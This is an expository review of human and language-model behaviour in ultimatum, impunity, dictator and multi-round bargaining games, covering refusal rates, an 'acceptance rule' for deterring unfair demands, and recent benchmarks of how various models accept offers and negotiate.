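Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, asked people for the lowest share of $10 they would accept and varied the source of the offer. The average minimum was $2.91 for offers from the person who would keep the rest, $2.08 for offers from a third party with nothing to gain, and $1.20 for offers drawn at random. Only the drop for random offers was statistically significant.

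The acceptance rule accepts a low random draw, just as one would accept a poor harvest. In the experiment, the average minimum people would accept from a random draw fell most of the way to zero. But the experiment had weaknesses. In two of the three versions, participants had to decide as both demander and responder before learning their role. In the third, the experimenters invented the offers and paid everyone a flat fee.

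Later studies avoided these problems and found much the same. Offerman (1999) found that people were 67% more likely to reduce another player's payoff after a harmful choice if that player had made it deliberately than if a computer had made it. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) used a game in which the first player can give money to the second, which the experimenter triples, or take money away. The second player can then send a reward or pay to reduce the first player's income. When a random device chose the first move, second players spent significantly less on retaliation. Some still paid to hurt a player who had only been lucky, so both the intention and the unequal outcome seem to matter. Carpenter and Matthews therefore overstate the result when they write, in *Beliefs, intentions, and evolution*, that the link between the two players' moves collapses when the first move is random.

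### Refusals that cost the demander nothing

In the *impunity game*, the responder can refuse her own share, but the demander keeps his. If she refuses $2 of the $10, she gets nothing and he still gets $8, so the gap between them widens from $6 to $8. Inequality aversion therefore implies that she always accepts. The acceptance rule implies the same, because the demander gets his money either way.

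*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) found that 30% to 40% of responders refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60% to 70% in the ultimatum game. About as many refused in a private version where the demander didn't learn what the responder had done, so these responders weren't punishing the demander or sending him a message.

Yamagishi and colleagues explain this by treating emotion as a commitment device. A person who gets angry enough to ignore the consequences will refuse an unfair offer even when accepting would pay her more. If others know this about her, they have a reason to offer more, just as Schelling's house seller had a reason to lower her price once she had seen the buyer's bet. In a private impunity game, the same anger costs her money and can't influence anybody, so on this view private refusals are a side effect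 of a disposition that earns her more in other situations.

The explanation is plausible, but private refusals are weak evidence for it. They show that people sometimes refuse without a strategic reason, which would be true even if anger had never earned anyone a better offer. The fall from 60–70% to 30–40% is better evidence that consequences matter, since about half the refusals disappear when refusing can't hurt the demander. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* also found some refusals in private and significantly more in public, where reputation could play a part.

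*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports fewer pointless refusals. The study recorded responders' brain activity and facial muscles during both games, and they rarely refused when refusing couldn't affect the demander's share. The paper presents this as evidence that people act on preferences about outcomes and aren't carried away by anger. Xiao and Houser (2005) found that responders refused unfair offers less often when they could send the demander a written message with their decision. Some refusals are apparently a way of complaining, and a free message serves that purpose just as well. But a message doesn't reduce the demander's payoff, so replacing refusals with complaints would make unfair demands more profitable.

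### How refusing low offers could evolve

Ichinose and Sayama point out that inequality aversion doesn't explain why people came to have such preferences. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) give one possible explanation in *Fairness versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*. In their model, offers and minimums evolve because players who earn more leave more descendants. If demanders know nothing about responders, both evolve towards zero, because refusing a low offer costs money and brings nothing in return. Minimums therefore fall, and offers follow.

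The result changes if demanders sometimes learn which offers a responder has accepted before. They then offer her no more than she has shown she will take, so accepting a low offer costs her money in later games. When demanders have this information often enough, both their offers and the minimums responders accept evolve towards an equal split.

A simplified version shows how much information this takes. Suppose some demanders always offer $1. The others offer $5, or $1 if they know the responder has accepted $1 before. A responder who accepts $1 gains $1 from each demander of the first kind and loses $4 each time one of the second kind knows she has accepted $1 before.

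| Demanders who always offer $1 | Refusing $1 pays if the others know her record |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 3% of the time |
| 50% | More than 25% of the time |
| 80% or more | Never |

Very little information is enough when most demanders adapt. This supports the view that refusing low offers is beneficial in a village where people talk, and it explains why refusing them brings no benefit in an anonymous experiment.

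Ichinose and Sayama object that the model doesn't account for demanders who can choose their partners. A responder known to insist on a high minimum may find nobody willing to deal with her. The objection doesn't apply to a town with one car seller and one buyer, but it would if there were several sellers.

Fair offers can persist even if some responders would accept unfair ones. Carpenter and Matthews describe a 1995 model by Gale, Binmore and Samuelson in which demanders can make only a fair offer or an unfair one. The population can settle in either of two stable states. In one, demanders make the unfair offer and responders accept it. In the other, demanders make the fair offer and a substantial share of responders would refuse an unfair one. If the choice is between offering $5 and $1, more than four-ninths of responders must be willing to refuse the $1. The rest can accept anything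 and still receive fair offers, as long as demanders can't tell who they are.

### How standards of fairness diverge

The explanations so far mostly treat an equal split as fair. Fehr and Schmidt justify this for laboratory experiments because people enter as equals, know nothing about each other, and the experimenter assigns their roles at random. Even in these experiments, people want different things. Andreoni and Vesterlund had 141 people play dictator games in which a dollar given up could be worth more or less than a dollar to the other player. They classed 44% as selfish, 35% as aiming for equal payoffs and 21% as trying to make the total as large as possible.

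Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences*, also found that many people care more about the total than about equality. In one of their games, 69% of participants chose 400 for themselves and 750 for the other player over 400 each. When choosing the larger total meant getting 25 less themselves, 49% still chose it. Someone who cares only about the total would accept every offer in the ultimatum game, because a refusal leaves both players with nothing, and so would be easy to exploit.

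Standards also change when people feel they have earned their position. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994), in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, gave the role of demander to those who scored highest on a general knowledge quiz. These demanders offered less than those who got the role by chance, but responders didn't refuse noticeably more often. Both sides seem to have thought the winner deserved more, so an earned role needn't lead to more refusals if both parties give it the same weight. Earning the money can also greatly reduce giving. When List and Cherry had people earn it in a quiz before playing a dictator game, about 90% gave nothing.

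In most disputes, each side can find a reason it deserves more. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of participants the file from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they tried to agree on a settlement while delay cost both money. Before bargaining, each privately said what settlement would be fair and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy.

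When participants knew their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. People who already knew their role seem to have interpreted the evidence in their own side's favor without noticing. The larger gap probably wasn't a bargaining tactic, since everyone had the same file and a reason to guess accurately.

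A gap like this can prevent any settlement. Suppose going to court would cost each side $5,000, and the plaintiff expects to win $40,000 while the defendant expects to pay $25,000. The plaintiff won't take less than $35,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $30,000, so no amount is acceptable to both, even though settling would save them $10,000 in total.

This is a serious problem for the acceptance rule, which makes deliberate exaggeration unprofitable but doesn't correct honest bias. If two people each sincerely think they deserve $5.50 of the $10, they lose about 18% of the money on average. Being refused may not change their minds either. Reuben and van Winden studied a game in which one player claims part of a second player's income, and the second can respond by destroying that income. Players who took what they considered an unfair amount felt more shame and guilt, especially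 after being punished, and this led them to claim less. A player who sincerely considers the claim fair has less to feel guilty about, and players in the study varied considerably in what they considered fair.

A direct attempt to reduce the bias worked better. In a later experiment with the same lawsuit, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked some participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Among these participants, 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% among those who weren't asked.

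## Language models in ultimatum, dictator and bargaining games

Researchers have also given these games to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some companies already let such models shop and negotiate for people, so it matters which offers the models accept. Unlike a person, a model can answer the same $4 offer a thousand times with no memory of its earlier answers, so a researcher can check directly whether it refuses at random or has a fixed minimum.

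The earliest comparisons with people are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced the models tested. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare language models with people in strategic games. In 2023, Aher and colleagues used language models to reproduce the general pattern of human play in the ultimatum game. Mei and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's models with 88,595 people and found the models' average play "statistically indistinguishable from a random human", though their choices gave more weight to the other player's interests. Another 2024 study on the list found that GPT-3.5 bargained much as people do, while GPT-4 was far more calculating. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate* (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform where two models can exchange several offers in an extended ultimatum game.

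### Which offers models accept

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on responders. The experiment tested twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each model responded twenty times to each of nine offers, which ranged from 10 to 50 points out of 100. The prompt described the game in neutral terms and asked for a single choice.

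The table shows what six of the models did in most of these games, and their average offers as demander. The first row gives the acceptance rule's limit, f/d, for a responder who thinks 50 points each is fair.

| Responder | Offer of 10 | Offer of 20 | Offer of 30 | Offer of 40 | Offer of 50 | Its own average offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule's limit | 56% | 62.5% | 71% | 83% | 100% | – |
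| Qwen3-8B | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | 60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | 22 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | 50 |

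The three models in the middle of the table seem to have a nearly fixed cut-off, and the other three give nearly the same answer to every offer. A demander who knew this could exploit the first four models in the table. If Qwen3-14B reliably accepts 30 points, he can keep 70, whereas the acceptance rule would have limited him to 50 on average. He can take at least 90 from Qwen3-8B. Nobody can exploit the last two models, but they refuse even an equal split. Two copies of Gemma-2-9B would almost always get nothing, since each offers about 22 points and refuses nearly every offer.

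Twenty games per offer are enough to reveal a firm cut-off but too few to check a probability. If a model's true acceptance rate for offers of 40 points were 83%, the observed rate could easily fall anywhere from 67% to 100% by chance. A demand for 60 points would earn the demander an average of 40 points at a 67% acceptance rate and 60 at 100%.

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) repeated each game 100 times but tested only one model, Google's Gemma-7B. The players divided totals of 2 to 10 in whole numbers. Corazzini and colleagues defined the model's minimum acceptable offer as the lowest one it accepted more than half the time. That minimum was about 1, and they concluded that the model accepts any positive offer.

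But a responder who followed the acceptance rule would get the same score. When an equal split is fair, the rule's limit on the probability of acceptance never falls below 50%, even if the demander asks for everything. The measure can't distinguish whether Gemma-7B might have accepted $1 out of $10 every time or only 55% of the time. A demander would average $9 in the first case and $4.95 in the second.

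The result is also surprising because Gemma-2-9B, a later model from the same developer, rejected nearly every offer. The two experiments used different prompts and settings, which may explain some of the difference.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) instead prompt the responder to state the smallest amount out of $100 that it would accept. This method can't detect random refusals in either people or models. The 2025 paper's prompt also includes an example in which the responder accepts $40, which might suggest an answer to the model.

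### How temperature affects refusals

When a language model chooses between "accept" and "reject", it first assigns a probability to each. A setting called *temperature* determines how closely its choices follow those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a model that assigns 83% to "accept" accepts 83% of the time. Lower temperatures favor the more likely answer, and at zero the model always gives that answer.

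More precisely, a temperature of T raises the odds of accepting to the power 1/T. Suppose a model follows the acceptance rule perfectly at a temperature of 1. The table shows how lowering the temperature would change its responses to two demands for a share of $10.

| Temperature | Accepts a $6 demand | Demander expects | Accepts a $9 demand | Demander expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | $5.00 | 56% | $5.00 |
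| 0.7 | 91% | $5.45 | 58% | $5.21 |
| 0.3 | 99.5% | $5.97 | 68% | $6.10 |
| 0 | 100% | $6.00 | 100% | $9.00 |

At temperature zero the model accepts every offer, because the rule's acceptance probabilities are all above half. Lowering the temperature to make a model more consistent would therefore also make it exploitable.

Corazzini and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and Bin Tareaf used 0.7, so their refusal rates aren't directly comparable. The calculation is exact only for a model that answers immediately. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the temperature affects the reasoning too, and the final answer may vary more or less than the table implies. It is probably safest to have ordinary software make the random draw, so that the model only has to work out what is fair and what the demander would gain.

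### Generosity or fear of refusal

In the ultimatum game, a player may offer half out of generosity or out of fear that the responder will reject a smaller offer. The dictator game removes the second motive because the other player cannot reject the split. Bin Tareaf's benchmarks for people are an average offer of 40% in the ultimatum game and an average gift of 28% in the dictator game. If similar people played both games, fear of rejection would account for roughly 12 percentage points of the average ultimatum offer.

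Bin Tareaf found that only one of twelve small models came within five percentage points of people's average offer in the ultimatum game, and none came that close to their average gift in the dictator game.

Comparing the models' offers with the offers they accept is another way to test whether they offer points to avoid refusal. A demander that did so only for that reason, and could predict the responses of a copy of itself, would offer just enough for the copy to accept. Qwen3-14B offered 50 points when a copy would have accepted 30, and Qwen2.5-7B offered 60 when a copy would have accepted 40. They may have been generous, failed to predict their own responses, or simply produced a familiar number. The last possibility is hard to dismiss because five of the twelve models, including these two, each had almost exactly the same average offer in every run of 50 games.

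When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players genders, Gemma-7B's offers averaged 46% to 48%. They interpret these offers as a sign of guilt about having more than the other player. They estimated the model's β, the weight on being ahead in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, at 0.54, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for people. But a selfish proposer who expected responders to insist on nearly half would make the same offers, and only a dictator game could distinguish the two motives.

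*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* has suitable prompts for such a comparison. In both games, the model divides $100 and answers with a single number. Another version of the dictator game multiplies every dollar given away by four, which helps distinguish kinds of generosity. A model that maximized its own payoff would give nothing. One that equalized payoffs would give $20, leaving each player with $80, and one that maximized the total would give all $100.

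Even then, a difference between the ultimatum and dictator games might come from the wording. *Benevolent Dictators* (2025), which gives models instructions from human dictator games, reports that their decisions are sensitive to slight changes in the prompt. A researcher therefore needs to test many versions of each prompt before attributing the difference to the risk of refusal.

### Wording, personas and reasoning

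A language model that followed the acceptance rule would respond the same way to any description of the same game. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this in seven economic tasks, including the ultimatum and dictator games. They rewrote each task many times without changing the payoffs, for example by calling a player "Employee 47" instead of "Player A". They fitted a simple statistical model to a language model's choices under some descriptions and used it to predict the language model's choices under another.

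The predictions were often worse than those of a statistical model fitted directly to the new description, so the language models were responding to more than the payoffs. Dong and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek-R1. Asking a model to reason step by step made its behavior more consistent on average but not in every case. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, did better than the others.

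Bin Tareaf found that presenting the same information in another form moved the average ultimatum offers of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by almost half of the amount being split, although each version had only two runs of 50 games. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, listing the two options in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

Sensitivity to wording is a problem for a responder because the demander often chooses the words. Suppose a model accepts a $6 demand 73% of the time under one wording and 93% under another. Averaged over the two wordings, it accepts 83% of the time, as the rule allows. But a demander who knows which wording works better will always use it and expect $5.58. To prevent this, the model has to keep its acceptance rate below the limit for every wording he might try.

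Personas can matter even more, since they change the goals the model is given. When Bin Tareaf told models to be self-interested, two that had cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma stopped cooperating entirely. This may be a reasonable way to follow the instruction. But asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points, even though that request says nothing about goals.

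In Corazzini and colleagues' experiment, the prompt named the players Joseph or Kelly, and their stated identity had only a small effect. Gemma-7B's minimum acceptable offer averaged about 1.52 when it played a male responder and 1.46 when it played a female one. Its offers also varied less when the responder was male.

Stakes are harder to study because the model plays for imaginary money. Corazzini and colleagues varied the total only between 2 and 10, and with whole-number offers this also changes which shares are possible. The smallest positive offer is a third of the money when the total is 3 but a tenth when it is 10. This makes their estimate of α, the model's aversion to receiving less than the other player, unreliable. Their value of 0.45 would imply that the model refuses anything below about 24% of the total, although they describe it as accepting any positive offer.

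People who let a model bargain for them may also care what others think of its refusals. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people how appropriate various choices were in the ultimatum and dictator games. They didn't consider a refusal less appropriate when a model made it on someone's behalf. But they judged small gifts in the dictator game and very generous offers in the ultimatum game to be less appropriate from a model than from a person.

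### Recall of published experiments

The ultimatum game appears in many textbooks and papers, so a model's training data probably covers both how people play and the argument that a selfish responder should accept any positive offer. A model that rejects unfair offers as often as people do may therefore be repeating that data, and so may one that accepts every positive offer.

Bin Tareaf tested this by giving the responder 40 points for refusing. A responder who wants as many points as possible should refuse every offer below 40. A model repeating the usual human result from memory would start accepting at about a third of the total, so responses to offers between 30 and 40 help distinguish the two.

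Only R1-Distill, a small model derived from a larger reasoning model, set the right cut-off for the new payoffs. It refused offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted those of 40 or more. Two other models moved their cut-offs part of the way, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40.

Qwen3-32B gives the clearest sign of recall. It had no cut-off in the ordinary game, but in the altered game it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, close to what people do in the ordinary game. It also followed the usual human pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma that Bin Tareaf altered so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff. It cooperated in the first nine rounds but betrayed its partner in 32% of the final rounds, where people in the ordinary game often betray.

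Recall probably doesn't explain everything, though. Bin Tareaf also asked the models to identify each game from its instructions, and their ability to do so didn't predict how they played. Training data about a game could still affect how a model plays even if it can't identify the game, so this is weaker evidence than the altered payoffs.

Passing the test doesn't make a model a good bargainer either. If refusing earns the responder 40 and the demander nothing, only 60 of the 100 points depend on a deal. A responder who thinks they should split those 60 equally wants 70 for herself and 30 for him. Under the acceptance rule, she would accept an offer of 40 at most half the time. R1-Distill accepts it, so a demander can keep 60, twice what she considers fair for him. A responder passes the test by making the best of an offer she has already seen, but doing so encourages demanders to make low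 offers.

Human-like emotional effects are also hard to interpret. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards sadness or disgust, which researchers have both linked to more refusals in people. Most models then refused unfair offers more often. The paper suggests that this could be because the training data contains many descriptions of the ultimatum game.

Larger models can also predict human choices without necessarily sharing human preferences. *BehaviorBench* (2026) measures the distance between a model's predictions and people's actual choices, with zero a perfect match. In one set of predictions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.2 for the dictator game and 8.9 for responders in the ultimatum game, while Claude Opus 5 scored 8.1 and 11.6. A model that can predict people's choices could imitate them when a prompt seems to call for it and act differently when it negotiates for a customer.

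### Larger models in repeated games

Bin Tareaf measured the acceptance curves of models much smaller than the leading ones. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models played 38 games, mostly for ten rounds against the same opponent, with neutral letters for the options and a temperature of 1. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. The nine leading models had only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, so their individual figures are rough.

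In the Nash demand game, where both players get nothing if their claims total more than 100%, Anthropic's models claimed 32% to 41% of the money on average. Two players who each claim 32% leave 36% unused, and two who each claim 41% leave 18%. An opponent who could predict these claims could take the rest, up to 68%. OpenAI's newest models claimed more. In games between different models, average claims ranged from 32% to 51%, so these models may lose more by claiming too little than by claiming too much.

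Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't predict how much a model claimed, so a developer can't assume that a cooperative model will be easy to bargain with, or that a model that makes modest claims will cooperate.

The models that did cooperate often punished betrayal more heavily than necessary. In Affonso's basic Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 3 points each if both cooperate, but one who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. A betrayal gains 2 points and retaliation in the next round takes away 3, so the other player could forgive up to a third of betrayals without making them worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5% of betrayals and Gemini 3 Flash after 0.3%. These rates look more like flat refusal than a calculated response, although they combine several games and include opponents that always betray, against which forgiveness would be useless.

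Repeated games can also give a false impression of how a model will act in a single encounter. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time until the ninth, but never in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer respond. A model like this might make fair offers to a regular supplier and much worse ones to a stranger.

New versions of a model may not keep the old version's policy. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. Size explains part of the OpenAI result, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. But someone who had watched an older model refuse thousands of low offers would still have little idea how often its replacement would refuse them, and a responder's reputation can't discourage unfair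 demands if each update makes it out of date.

### Negotiations with several rounds

Most negotiations involve more than one offer. Researchers studying them usually first report how often the parties agree, but this can be misleading. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compares 13 language models in price negotiations. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement 99.9% of the time when a worthwhile deal existed, but won only 52% of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed at least 97% of the time and won 69%. In the used car example, where the surplus is $3,000, these shares would be worth about $1,570 and $2,080.

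Scoring models by their share of the surplus creates a different problem. A model that always settled on an equal split would score 50%, below both of these. Developers who trained for a higher score would reward demands for more than half. Such demands work only while the other side keeps accepting them, and a model that made them would do worse if it met many responders who used the acceptance rule.

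In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), five parties negotiate, and each honest party has a minimum below which it should walk away. The two models that didn't reason before answering often accepted less than their minimum, which inflated their agreement rates. A model that accepts less than it could get by leaving isn't following the acceptance rule either. Two of the reasoning models reached agreement more than 94% of the time without special help.

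*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a similar difference between stronger and weaker language models in simulated supply chains, where the parties have private information. It compared the language models with a mathematical model of rational bargainers, who should agree within two rounds whenever a deal is worthwhile. The stronger language models achieved more of the possible gain and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off.

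Language models don't necessarily bargain better when they know what the other party wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave models information about the other side's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The models described those preferences accurately in their reasoning, but the informed side didn't reliably get better results. Opening offers influenced the final agreement more than each side's preferences did. In TERMS-Bench, models won less of the surplus when they had informative clues about the other party.

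This weakens the main argument for the acceptance rule when the demander is a language model, because the demander has to use its prediction of the responder's behavior to make a better offer. A model may still demand $7 after correctly predicting that the responder will refuse. Cosentino and colleagues also had models state what the other side should give in return for each concession. The models' individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

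Specialized programs may be able to exploit this weakness. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put language models in a simulated market with other kinds of negotiating software, including programs that follow fixed rules or search through possible offers. The language models lost to the two strongest of these in the large majority of comparisons. The paper warns about training a negotiator without rivals by rewarding it for closing deals. Such a reward would also teach a responder to accept nearly any offer, because refusing one earns nothing.

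The instructions people write for a model affect its results too. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. Warmth, dominance and planning, all familiar from research on human negotiators, mattered to how well the agents did. But a prompt that does well against a particular group of opponents may not be a good policy once they can adapt to it.

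*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, may negotiate, and then buy. Researchers can use it to test whether one agent can manipulate another. Since customers can choose among several businesses, researchers could also study whether a model considers the other side's alternatives when it decides whether to refuse an offer.

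### Tests of bargaining theory

The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing tests of whether models make commitments that would prevent safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave all parties at least as well off. The acceptance rule couldn't deter a model that had hastily committed itself to a large demand.

DiGiovanni lists several other failures to look for. A model might not suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help, misunderstand the term, or be too confident about questions that experts still dispute. It might also fail to investigate before a high-stakes decision, even when it has time. The plan is to test models first in conversations, then in negotiations through other agents they control, and later in more realistic simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy.

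According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers had posted a brief report on their first tests of whether models would make such commitments. They were also building a benchmark for reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, but a staff shortage was slowing the work. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to continue the tests and what should count as an unambiguous mistake. The agenda and the update give no failure rates for particular models. DiGiovanni's impression, which he presents as anecdotal, is that current models are mostly poor at this kind of reasoning, even with a lot of background material.

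None of these experiments gives a model the acceptance rule and measures how closely the model follows it, and none lets two models read each other's programs before they bargain. Other researchers may have tried one or the other. The refusal rates above can't substitute for such tests, because nobody told those models what to consider fair or how often to refuse.

A useful test would state the fair share and vary the demand, the wording and what the demander would get without a deal. It would have to record the model's decisions as well as its explanations, because a model could calculate that it should accept 83% of the time and then accept every time. Distinguishing an acceptance rate of 83% from one of 85% would take about 2,000 responses. That would be a large experiment with people, but Affonso collected 826,990 decisions from language models.
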